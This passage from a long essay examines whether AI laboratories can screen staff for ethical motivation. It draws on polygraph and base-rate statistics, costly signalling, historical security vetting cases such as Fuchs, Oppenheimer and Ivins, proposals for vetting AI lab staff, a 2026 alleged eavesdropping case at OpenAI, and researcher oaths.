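Examiners who try to catch most of the spies will fail about 200 loyal employees for every spy they catch, and they can avoid this only by letting most of the spies pass. The committee judged the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. It accepted that testing might still deter some spies from applying and frighten others into confessing, which can happen even if the machine doesn't work, as long as people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports that the department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, later narrowed its polygraph programme from more than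 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500.

### References and past conduct

Former colleagues have seen a candidate work when she wasn't trying to impress an interviewer. QIC-WD's *Reference Checks* (2020), a summary for American child welfare agencies, reports a moderate link between references and later job performance. It also says that after former employees sued over what employers had said about them, many companies stopped giving references or would confirm only that the person had worked there. References can also be unfair. The Conversation's *Will checking character references really help you find the best candidate* describes research in which letters about women contained more doubts and faint praise than letters about men, a difference that disappeared when referees filled in a structured questionnaire.

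The best evidence on whether past conduct predicts later misconduct comes from medicine. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 doctors disciplined by state medical boards with 469 controls. The disciplined doctors had about three times the odds of having behaved unprofessionally as students. In an earlier, smaller study, *Unprofessional Behavior in Medical School*, 38% of the disciplined doctors had worrying notes in their student files, against 19% of the others.

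This difference is real, and it is based on people's behaviour, which is harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire. It would still be a poor reason to expel a student. HealthDay's *Bad Students Can Turn Out to Be Bad Doctors* reports that boards discipline only about 0.3% of American doctors. Based on the percentages in the earlier study, the chance for a doctor with a worrying note is about 0.6%. The chance over a whole career is presumably higher, but even if it were 3%, it would be only about 6% for a doctor with a note. It makes more sense to use such records to decide whom to supervise. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends that boards ask applicants about discipline during their training, partly so that they can monitor doctors more closely.

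An AI laboratory would have trouble getting comparable records. The candidate's last employer is probably a competitor and may regard its safety failures as trade secrets. That employer may also unknowingly recommend an engineer who hid a failed check, and warn against one who went to a journalist.

### Looking for malevolence

Instead of trying to find good motives, a laboratory could look for very bad ones. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, would like to keep certain people away from powerful positions, including control of advanced AI. They have four overlapping traits in mind, which psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

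- Machiavellianism, or manipulating people for one's own ends;
- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance with a hunger for admiration;
- psychopathy, which combines callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt;
- sadism, or enjoying other people's pain.

Slight versions of these traits are common, and Althaus and Baumann worry mainly about the few people who have them to an extreme degree.

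Most existing measures are interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent psychopath can lie in both. Diagnosed psychopaths are probably not the most dangerous, because doctors tend to examine people whose problems have become severe or who have committed a crime, and a patient and charming schemer avoids both. Althaus and Baumann therefore want measures that people can't manipulate, and one of their suggestions is to question the person's former associates.

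*Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* proposes using measures of malevolence on staff at AGI laboratories and argues that even imperfect screening is probably better than none. In the comments, a psychologist who had studied the problem for his doctorate disagreed. He had found that measures that are harder to fake are also much noisier, so fakeable questionnaires often predict an individual's behaviour better despite their biases. Another commenter replied that researchers could combine several noisy measures, such as brain activity, changes in pupil size and the startle reflex, if their errors were unrelated.

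The psychologist's position is stronger for now, since nobody in the exchange could point to a measure ready for use in hiring. A working test of malevolence would be valuable, but it wouldn't check most of what the motive condition requires. It wouldn't flag Helen, or an intellectualist who builds AGI because the problem is interesting, because neither is a sadist.

### Why most of those who fail may be suitable

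The polygraph table illustrates a problem that affects any search for a rare trait, however good the test. The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait. Suppose 50 of a laboratory's 5,000 staff are unsuitable, a base rate of 1%, and a test catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It catches 40 unsuitable people and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 4,950 suitable people, so only 40 of the 535 people flagged, or about 7.5%, are unsuitable.

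If the base rate of unsuitable people is *b*, and the test flags a share *s* of them and a share *f* of suitable people, then the proportion of flagged people who are unsuitable is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is small, this proportion depends mostly on *f*. For half of those flagged in this example to be unsuitable, the test would have to wrongly flag only about 0.8% of suitable people, instead of 10%.

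The table shows what happens if only 5 of the 5,000 are unsuitable, and if the laboratory adds another test of the same quality whose errors are independent.

| Unsuitable staff | Rule for flagging | Unsuitable people caught | Suitable people flagged | Unsuitable share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Fails a single test | 40 | 495 | 7.5% |
| 5 | Fails a single test | 4 | About 500 | 0.8% |
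| 50 | Fails both tests | 32 | About 50 | 39% |
| 5 | Fails both tests | About 3 | About 50 | 6% |
| 50 | Fails either test | 48 | About 940 | 5% |

Requiring people to fail both tests helps a great deal, but it misses 18 of the 50 unsuitable people instead of 10. The improvement also depends on the two tests making independent errors, which is hard to achieve. Someone who looks nervous in an interview will probably look nervous on a polygraph. If half of the 495 suitable people who failed the original test also failed the other one, only about 11% of those who failed both would be unsuitable.

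The figure of 80% is itself optimistic. If a laboratory used an integrity test to flag the lowest-scoring 10% of its staff, and the test had a correlation of 0.32 with misconduct, it would catch about a third of the worst 1%. At a correlation of 0.15 it would catch about a fifth. (Both figures assume bell curves again.)

Screening can still be useful. Doctors use imperfect tests to decide who needs a more accurate one, and a laboratory could do the same. If it cost $5,000 to investigate each of the 535 people flagged, the laboratory would spend about $67,000 for each unsuitable person caught, which is cheap for a company that pays its engineers more than that. But this works only if the investigation is more accurate than the screening. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up test, and a test of motives wouldn't have one either.

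A laboratory could also reject everyone who failed. That may be tolerable in hiring if the laboratory has twenty good applicants for each post, though some of those it turned away would go to its competitors. Dismissing 495 suitable employees to remove 40 unsuitable ones would be much harder to defend.

### What a sacrifice can show

A candidate can't fake giving up money the way she can fake an answer in an interview. Economists call an act a costly signal if it is evidence of a trait because people without the trait would find the act too burdensome. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained how employers could infer from a degree that a worker was able, even if she had learned nothing useful, provided that studying was harder for less able people.

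Suppose a candidate is asked to make a sacrifice to show that her motives are sincere. She loses *K* by making it, and being accepted as sincere is worth *R* to her in pay, prestige and future prospects. An insincere candidate makes the sacrifice if *K* is less than *R*. A sincere one also values the good she expects to do, at *v*, so she makes it if *K* is less than *R* + *v*. The sacrifice therefore separates them only when *K* is between *R* and *R* + *v*. If *K* is smaller, both make the sacrifice, and if it is larger, neither does.

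Lower pay can screen out insincere candidates. Suppose that a laboratory pays $200,000 a year less than its competitors, and that the prestige of working there is worth $120,000 a year to any candidate. A candidate who doesn't care about the good she could do there would be $80,000 a year worse off, so she goes elsewhere. A sincere candidate who values that good at $150,000 a year accepts, because she would be $70,000 better off.

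If the job also comes with shares that the candidate expects to gain $2 million a year in value, it is worth $2.12 million a year to the insincere candidate, who will readily accept a $200,000 pay cut to get it. To separate the sincere candidate from the insincere one, the laboratory would need to require a sacrifice of between $2.12 million and $2.27 million. Nobody can value an AI company's shares that precisely, since a 10% error is larger than the gap between the two candidates. When pay is very high, a modest sacrifice is therefore almost no evidence of sincerity.

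Giving up the shares themselves would bring the reward back down to $120,000, so the original pay cut would work again. An engineer without shares also gains less from an early launch, so she is more likely to be careful even if she gave them up only to impress people.

To be evidence of sincerity, a sacrifice has to be voluntary, hard to reverse and not offset by a hidden reward. Jacob Coxon gave up the Anthropic shares he was about to receive, and he couldn't have expected the audience he got. The next researcher who resigns in public can reasonably hope for a large audience and perhaps a book contract, so her resignation will be weaker evidence of sincerity than his.

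Dissent from inside a company is also better evidence of a researcher's values when it is risky for the dissenter. If a company lets its staff speak freely, as Anthropic did with Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, a careerist can dissent too. Laboratories should still protect dissent, because hearing about a danger matters more than finding out which researchers are brave.

Even a convincing sacrifice shows only that the candidate values something above pay, just as turning down Meta's money does. Martin's pay cut didn't make him careful. Judging candidates by their sacrifices also favours people who can afford to make them. An engineer with debts and a sick parent may care more about strangers than a rich colleague does, but be unable to prove it.

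### Tests that people can prepare for

Once candidates know what a laboratory is looking for, they can practise. An ambitious applicant will soon learn to mention future generations, admit to a minor weakness and describe a time when colleagues outvoted him. *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* mentions that talent programmes offering money and prestige attract people who exaggerate their altruism to get in. The polygraph has a similar problem. The National Research Council found that people can alter every reaction it measures by deliberate mental or physical effort, and that some can escape detection this way, at least in laboratory experiments. A professional spy has more reason to learn these techniques than a loyal employee, so practice can make a test least reliable on the people it is meant to catch.

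One answer is to test people without their knowing. According to a comment on the same post, some police forces secretly set up situations in which an officer could behave dishonestly, to see whether the officer does. A laboratory could plant a fault in a model and see whether the engineer on duty reported it. This would come close to Kant's shopkeeper with a customer who can't count, since the engineer would believe that nobody would find out.

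The test would work best the first few times. Engineers talk to each other, and they would soon suspect that any strange result at eleven at night might be a trap. A selfish engineer would then report it to protect herself, and the test would no longer reveal much about her motives. It would still be worth doing as a way of monitoring conduct, because she would be reporting real faults as well.

### Values after the hiring decision

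A test describes a person on the day she takes it. Althaus and Baumann say that malevolent traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime, so the results of a good test for them might remain useful for years. Concern for strangers may be less durable under pressure. In *The Devil Is in the Third Year* (2009), Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues followed American medical students and found that their scores on an empathy questionnaire fell in the third year, when they began spending much of their time with patients. Other researchers replied that the falls in such studies were small and that students who describe themselves as less empathetic don't necessarily treat patients worse. The study is therefore only weak evidence of how demanding work might affect AI researchers.

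An engineer's behaviour can also change while her values stay the same. Suppose she would sacrifice $50,000 to spare outsiders a certain risk, and fears discovery as much as a loss of $20,000. She will refuse a shortcut that would earn her a $20,000 bonus. Four years later she owns a large block of shares, and taking the shortcut to launch on time would add $100,000 to their value. She cares about outsiders as much as before, but now she takes it. A laboratory that had correctly assessed her values when it hired her would still have mispredicted her behaviour.

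Testing everyone each year would catch some changes in values but also produce more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 10% of suitable people each time, and the errors are independent from year to year, it will flag about 41% of them at least once in five years. If the same people failed every year, fewer would be flagged, but those people would remain under unjustified suspicion.

### Knowing ethics and acting on it

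Laboratories could test researchers' knowledge of ethics instead, because examiners can mark it, but such knowledge may not predict better behaviour. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, reports a survey of American professors of ethics, other philosophers and professors in other subjects. About 60% of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, against 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 33% and 45% in the other two groups. In other matters, such as voting and answering students' emails, the ethicists generally behaved much like their colleagues.

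A single dinner is a small sample of conduct, and the survey relied partly on what the professors said about themselves. It also compared academics only with other academics, so it doesn't show that learning ethics has no effect. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer found that university students bought somewhat less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it. Studying a specific question may therefore change what people do about it. But an examiner can infer very little from a candidate's ability to explain Kant about whether she will run the harsher check.

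### Excluding people and certifying them

It is much easier to show that some people are unsuitable than to show that the rest are good. A single documented act can be enough to exclude someone. If an engineer has falsified a containment test, the laboratory has a strong reason to keep him away from the next one, whatever his motives were. No single act is equally strong evidence that someone is good, since an engineer who once ran a stricter check may have done it because her manager was in the room.

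A pass can add little to what was already known. Of the 5,000 staff, 99% are suitable, compared with 99.8% of those who passed the test. Certificates for those who passed would nearly always be correct, but so would certificates issued to all 5,000 without a test.

Certifying ethical motivation would be worse, because strong concern for strangers is probably much less common than suitability. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidates would make real sacrifices to protect strangers. If 90% of them pass an interview about their values, and 60% of the others pass because they know what to say, the laboratory will certify 660 people. Only 180 of those, or 27%, would make such sacrifices.

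Managers might then trust the certificate more than it deserves. The National Research Council warned that officials who had too much faith in the polygraph might relax their other security measures. Similarly, an AI laboratory whose engineers had all passed a test of character could stop requiring a second engineer to approve each important step, even though that check works on selfish people, many of whom would have passed the test.

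## Security vetting in weapons, pathogen and AI laboratories

Governments have vetted scientists for dangerous work since the Second World War, mostly to find out whether they might betray secrets rather than whether they care about other people. Investigators look mainly into a person's past, friends, debts and health. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They call personnel security, the profession that tries to stop insiders, immature compared with cyber security, and say that many of its practices have little evidence behind them. Its best-known cases are failures, because spies who are deterred from applying go unnoticed.

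### Klaus Fuchs

In 1941 the physicist Klaus Fuchs joined Britain's secret research on an atomic bomb. He was a refugee from Germany, where he had belonged to the Communist Party. The German consul in Bristol had reported this to the British in 1934, but MI5, the security service, was reluctant to believe Nazi officials about one of their enemies, and the project needed physicists. Fuchs soon began passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Britain made him a citizen in 1942 and sent him to the United States at the end of 1943, where the Americans relied on the British clearance. At Los Alamos he worked on the plutonium bomb and described it in detail to a Soviet courier. After the war he took a senior post at Britain's atomic research centre. MI5 reviewed his case again and left him in place. In 1949 codebreakers reading old Soviet telegrams led investigators to him, and he confessed the following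 January.

MI5 had the most important fact about Fuchs, his communist past, in its files, but had difficulty deciding what it meant. Many refugee scientists had left-wing pasts, and most of those who worked on the bomb gave nothing away. A rule against former communists would have stopped Fuchs, but it would also have excluded some loyal physicists. It probably wouldn't have stopped Theodore Hall, who also gave the Soviets secrets from Los Alamos, because he arrived there as a teenager with very little past to investigate.

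Neither man did it mainly for money. Fuchs said he had accepted £100 once, as a token of his commitment. He believed in Soviet communism and thought that Britain and America were content to let Germany and Russia destroy each other. Hall feared what would happen if only one country had the bomb. Both might have impressed an employer looking for people who would take personal risks for the good of humanity. Each had also decided, without knowing about the other, that the Soviet Union should have the secret. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, since anyone with access to the design could have leaked it.

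### Robert Oppenheimer

Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos during the war, lost his clearance in 1954, although no inquiry has proved that he gave away a secret. His wife, his brother and many of his friends had been communists. In 1943 he told Army security officers that somebody had tried to get secrets for the Soviet Union, but he invented parts of the story, partly to protect a friend, Haakon Chevalier. The Army kept him on. In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission reviewed his file, which included the Chevalier affair, and cleared him again.

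Two years later Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists who advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which some of them thought might become a weapon of genocide. President Truman ordered the programme anyway. In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance, and its list of charges included both his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his old friendships.

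In the spring of 1954, a three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case and advised, by two votes to one, against restoring his security clearance, although it found him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets. His lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb troubled the majority. The physicist Edward Teller, who had campaigned for the bomb, testified that he didn't think Oppenheimer was disloyal, but would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

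In June the commissioners agreed with the board by four votes to one, a day before the consulting contract for which Oppenheimer needed the clearance was due to end. They cited "fundamental defects" in his character, pointing to his lies and his associations, and said that his views on the hydrogen bomb had played no part. The law allowed this because it required the Commission to consider a person's character as well as their loyalty. Henry Smyth, the commissioner who dissented, found no evidence in the record that Oppenheimer had ever revealed a secret.

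In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance because the Commission had broken its own rules. The process was unfair in other ways too, such as the FBI listening to his conversations with his lawyers. Granholm's order doesn't establish that he would have won a fair hearing, and lying to security officers about a Soviet approach is a good reason to refuse someone a clearance. But the Commission knew about the lie when it cleared him in 1947. The main changes by 1954 were in the political climate and his advice on the hydrogen bomb.

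A broad test of character can punish dissent even if every finding is true. Suppose that 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 staff have done something an examiner could count as evidence of bad character, and that 20 of the 1,000 have criticised their managers. The managers won't re-examine everyone, because they would lose 300 people. If they re-examine only the critics, they will find such evidence against about six of them, and each of the six dismissals will be based on accurate facts. An outside reviewer who reads the six files will see nothing wrong unless she asks why the managers didn't re-examine the other 980 staff.

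Ethical motivation is at least as broad a criterion as character. The examiners at an AI laboratory would probably also want to build the next model, and they might find it hard to understand, and therefore trust, an engineer who doesn't want to.

### The people who handle nuclear weapons

The American armed forces use a narrower test for people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense set up its Personnel Reliability Program in the early 1960s. The details have changed over the years, but it works roughly as follows:

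1. *Screening.* Investigators check the person's background, and medical staff review her health records. An officer known as the certifying official reads the results, confirms that she is qualified for the job, interviews her and decides whether to certify her.
2. *Continuous observation.* Supervisors, colleagues and doctors have to report anything that might make her unreliable, such as heavy drinking, debts or a sudden change of mood. She has to report her own problems too, including any new medicine.
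3. *Removal.* The official can suspend her for a short problem, such as a course of strong painkillers. For a serious one, such as drug abuse, negligence or a criminal conviction, he can decertify her, and she then loses the job.

The forces also use the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each person must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong.

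Herbert Abrams, a physician at Stanford, reported in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991) that the programme removed 2.5% to 5% of its certified members each year. At those rates, a member had a 12% to 23% chance of being removed within five years, and a laboratory with 5,000 staff would lose 125 to 250 people a year.

All these people had passed the screening, so either it had missed something or they had changed since. This is good evidence for watching people after hiring them, but poor evidence of how much danger the programme prevented. Drug abuse was a common reason for removal, and nobody knows what a sergeant who smoked marijuana would have done if he had stayed. Observation also depends on people reporting themselves, and an officer who tells a doctor he is depressed may lose his post, which gives him a reason not to see the doctor.

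Certified people can still break rules if their commanders give them a reason to. In 2014 the Air Force implicated about 90 missile officers at Malmstrom base in Montana in cheating on monthly proficiency tests, or in knowing about the cheating and not reporting it. Investigators put much of the blame on commanders who used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed perfect marks even though 90% was enough to pass. Vetting had established that these officers were sober, solvent and loyal, but it hadn't made them honest about a test that could hold back their careers. AI laboratories need a fairly similar kind of honesty from engineers on the night before a launch.

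The forces have also rejected someone for asking a conscientious question. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and eventually discharged him. It had a reason, because the threat of retaliation is weaker if crews might stop to argue. But Hering had noticed that the programme checks the reliability of everyone in the chain except the person who gives the order. An AI laboratory has less excuse for removing people who ask such questions, because it can nearly always wait for an answer.

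### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent two decades working on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court heard the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from, and some of Ivins's colleagues never believed he did it.

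A panel of psychiatrists and other experts then read his medical records, with a judge's permission. *The Amerithrax Case*, the report it completed in 2010, describes a long history of mental illness that began before the Army hired him. He had been obsessed with a college sorority for decades and had broken into its houses. The year before the attacks, he told a therapist about a plan to poison a young woman he knew. The panel concluded that this history should have disqualified him from a security clearance and from working with anthrax, and that the Army could have learned much of it by following up on information it already had.

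The panel's chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had worked with the FBI as a consultant, and the panel already knew whose records to read. An investigator in 2001 would have had thousands of files on people with access to dangerous microbes, and no suspect. Suppose that 14,000 scientists had such access and that 15% of them had ever seen a psychiatrist. A rule against psychiatric treatment would have removed 2,100 people in order to exclude Ivins, and it would have discouraged the rest from seeking treatment. A rule against people who had committed burglaries or planned to poison someone would have excluded Ivins and hardly anybody else. But that rule would have worked only if the Army had received his therapist's notes, and patients who expect their notes to be shared will tell their therapists less.

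After the FBI named Ivins, officials considered requiring a reliability programme like the nuclear one in every American laboratory that handles the most dangerous pathogens. The government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended against it in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). The board found little evidence that such a programme could identify the next attacker, and feared that it would drive good scientists out of the field. The FBI already checked everyone with access for criminal convictions, links to terrorism and similar grounds for refusal. The board preferred to strengthen those checks and encourage a culture in which scientists take responsibility for safety and speak up about colleagues who worry them.

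The board's advice seems right about a national scheme, but a culture of responsibility would have had trouble detecting Ivins too. Many colleagues considered him eccentric but pleasant, and in 2003 he received the Defense Department's highest civilian award. Investigators later emphasised the long hours he had spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters went out. If the laboratory had followed something like the two-person rule, he couldn't have prepared spores there without a partner noticing, even if nobody else had learned what his therapist knew. The FBI also suspected that he hoped an attack would rescue his struggling vaccine programme. If so, he may have believed that he was still doing his job of protecting people from anthrax.

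### Who wants vetting at AI laboratories

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI laboratories should do, and received 51 replies, 25 of them from laboratory staff. One optional statement was that laboratories should perform rigorous background checks before appointing directors, senior executives and key employees. Of the 38 people who answered it, 31 (82%) agreed and 2 disagreed. Average agreement across all 50 statements was slightly higher, at 85%, and 84% wanted at least two people to make critical decisions about models. Laboratory staff supported background checks somewhat more strongly than other respondents, but the difference was not statistically significant.

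The statement doesn't specify what a check should look for, so people who want to find spies and people who want to find psychopaths could both agree with it. None of the 50 practices was a test of employees' motives.

For the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and proposed three regimes for AI:

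- Congress could make security standards compulsory for high-risk developers, with inspections and penalties.
- The government could buy AI only from developers that meet its standards.
- The industry could certify its own members.

They also described a weaker fourth approach, in which companies regulate themselves and the government helps those that ask. They expected compulsory standards to give the most security and cost the industry the most.

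Under the voluntary approach, officials could help laboratories vet staff in several ways. They could give ordinary security clearances to people in sensitive roles, then automatically check criminal, financial and terrorism databases for as long as those people held them. Only American citizens could get a clearance. Officials could instead investigate people without issuing a clearance, for instance to look for links with foreign intelligence services, and let the laboratory decide what to do. These investigations could include foreigners but would need new legal powers. In the simplest option, the laboratory would submit names and get back a pass or a fail. Chemical plants once had to do this, and the screening identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. That number doesn't show how many of the ten were dangerous, or how many dangerous people passed.

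According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum doesn't require companies to vet anyone.

*Just Security* proposes matching the checks to the damage each person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists. People who query unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, would answer questions about their travel, contacts and financial ties abroad. The few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or disable its safeguards would face the most rigorous investigation.

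Investigating only the staff who can access the model weights also limits the damage from false alarms. If an investigation wrongly flags 10% of suitable people, a laboratory that investigated all 5,000 of its staff would put about 500 under suspicion. If it investigated only the 100 with access to the weights, it would wrongly flag about 10, and could then look into those cases properly.

No background check covers the AI agents that work under an employee's account. Martin and Mercer are mainly concerned with such systems. They think organisations should treat these systems as insiders, because organisations give them access and have to trust them. Just Security suggests that laboratories log the inputs and outputs of their internal models, which would record both what the employee asked for and what the agents did.

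### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, about a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need an export licence to give any foreign person access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for all of them, and it also cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations. Just Security points out that this settled the matter only for those two models, and cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models altogether.

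Export law can have this effect because it treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as exporting it to her home country. The letter required no investigation of any individual. A foreign engineer who had worked on Mythos 5 for a year lost access to it because of her citizenship, and any safety test she was running had to be finished by someone else or abandoned.

A rule based on nationality is easy to apply, but it affects a large share of the field. Just Security quotes an estimate that in July 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. The figure overstates how many such a rule would exclude, because many of them have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom ordinary export rules don't count as foreign persons. Chinese citizens without permanent residence would have the most trouble. The government's policy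 is to deny them licences for military technical data, so laboratories may have to keep them away from tests of whether a model can help people make weapons. A laboratory that excludes good researchers from this safety work may miss dangers.

Researchers who feel unwelcome can also go elsewhere, and China is recruiting. If an American laboratory turns away a careful Chinese engineer because she might take its secrets home, she may go home anyway and make a competitor more capable. Anyone who defends the rule on security grounds has to account for that risk.

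### The recorder behind the television

AI laboratories face a real threat of theft. NDTV reports that in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. According to Mint, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all warned their staff about spies, and OpenAI's training includes the case of a stranger with a child who befriends an employee at a playground. *Help wanted*, in The Straits Times, describes how companies have also hired former intelligence officers to protect themselves, mostly at salaries between $200,000 and about $500,000.

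On 30 September, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. The company put a camera there, and on 5 October it filmed an engineer named Abdulrahman Alfozan looking behind the television. This account comes from the criminal complaint, as summarised in Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. Security staff found a similar device that day in a bag with his wallet and identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

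In October, prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). In November they told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. But at a bail hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings. Judge Alex Tse said that for now there was "no spy story" and ordered his release on a $1 million bond, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence wants a delay.

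A background check would have found little to worry about. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) lists his degrees from MIT and Berkeley, his internships at Meta, Microsoft and SAP, and his eleven years in California. He is a Saudi citizen but, according to the complaint, has been a permanent resident of the United States since 2020, so ordinary export rules would have treated him like an American. Requiring a full security clearance would have excluded him, along with every other non-citizen employee.

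If the charge is true, the important events probably happened after OpenAI hired him in July 2025. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, and that he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Yearly questions about foreign contacts might have revealed the job offer if he had answered honestly. The database checks that come with a clearance probably wouldn't have, because a job offer wouldn't appear in criminal or credit records. If the charge is false, a laboratory that had rejected him for his nationality would have turned away an innocent engineer without learning of its mistake.

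According to the prosecutors, the evidence against him came from finding the device and filming the room. Both methods would have worked just as well against a citizen, a bribed cleaner or an idealist like Fuchs.

### The people who complained about security

Some OpenAI staff weren't surprised by the recorder. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV, former employees said they had been warning managers and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some of those who complained came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, has restricted access to sensitive work and keeps its model weights elsewhere. If the complaints were accurate, the company could have reduced its risk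 from spies by limiting what each employee could see, without investigating anyone.

One of the people who complained was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who wrote an internal memo in 2023 entitled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider hacked into the company. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner has said that the document in question was harmless and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for taking his memo to the board. OpenAI has said that his security warnings had nothing to do with his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the case illustrates a conflict that vetting will make more common. The people who care most about a danger are the most likely to take documents to someone who might act on them, and a security officer will see this as mishandling documents.

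Vetting with government help could make such disputes harder to resolve. California law entitles job applicants to a copy of certain background reports prepared by outside investigators. Security specialists object that a laboratory can't show a suspected spy what it knows, and Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the laboratory only a recommendation. This would protect the government's sources, but an engineer who lost her access because of a recommendation might never learn the reason, or whether it was connected to a complaint she had made. Oppenheimer, by contrast, received a list of charges. Allowing an appeal to someone outside the laboratory who could read the full file would reduce this danger, particularly if that person could also see how often the laboratory reported its critics.

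### Loyalty and concern for strangers

An employee can protect every secret and still put the public at risk. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". An executive who puts off safety work to keep his company ahead may be completely loyal to it. He would pass an investigation into his debts and foreign contacts, which would not cover the decisions that worry DePue. The people at the top are the hardest to screen, like the president in Hering's question. Even if security staff found a problem with an executive, they might not be able to do much about it. "Security teams don't have a veto," a recruiter of corporate security chiefs told The Straits Times, talking about executives' private lives.

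Vetting for trustworthiness is still useful, even to someone who cares only about ethics, because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards and pass it to people who would never have installed any. This risk justifies investigating the few people who can access the weights, but it does little to justify investigating what people think of their employer's plans.

Concern for others can even count against a candidate. The government's guidelines for security clearances, which Just Security recommends adapting for the most sensitive roles, list foreign influence as a risk. An engineer who regularly calls her parents in Chengdu is easier to blackmail than one who hasn't spoken to his for years, and an investigator would be right to note the difference. But she may also be the one who would stay late to run the harsher check. If the laboratory made it impossible for one person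 to copy the weights, a blackmailer would gain much less by threatening her parents, and the laboratory would have less reason to reject her.

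## Oaths, codes of ethics and the right to refuse

Vetting protects an employer from its staff, whereas the oaths proposed for AI researchers are promises to the public, usually modelled on the Hippocratic Oath for doctors. An oath costs almost nothing to introduce and needs no investigators, but a dishonest researcher can swear it too. Its value therefore depends on whether anyone could enforce it and whether an honest researcher could keep it without losing her job.

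### What researchers would swear

Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project, suggested in *Science and Humanity in the 21st Century* (1999) that students should take an oath or pledge when they receive a science degree. He claimed only that it would have symbolic value and might make young scientists think about wider issues. The same year he endorsed a pledge from the American student branch of Pugwash. Signers promise to work for a better world, to consider the ethics of their work before they act, and not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment", as British Pugwash's *The Student / Young Pugwash Oath* words it.

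Nearly everyone in AI could sign the pledge because of the word "intended". Martin, who cut short a containment test to save lives, could sign with a clear conscience. Even people who design weapons mostly hope to prevent wars. But the biologist Lewis Wolpert thought the pledge would keep scientists out of all defence work. He asked whether anyone would have praised Western physicists for refusing to build the atomic bomb if Germany had then built one and won the war. Because the pledge can be read in both ways, it gives little guidance to an engineer whose laboratory has just signed a military contract.

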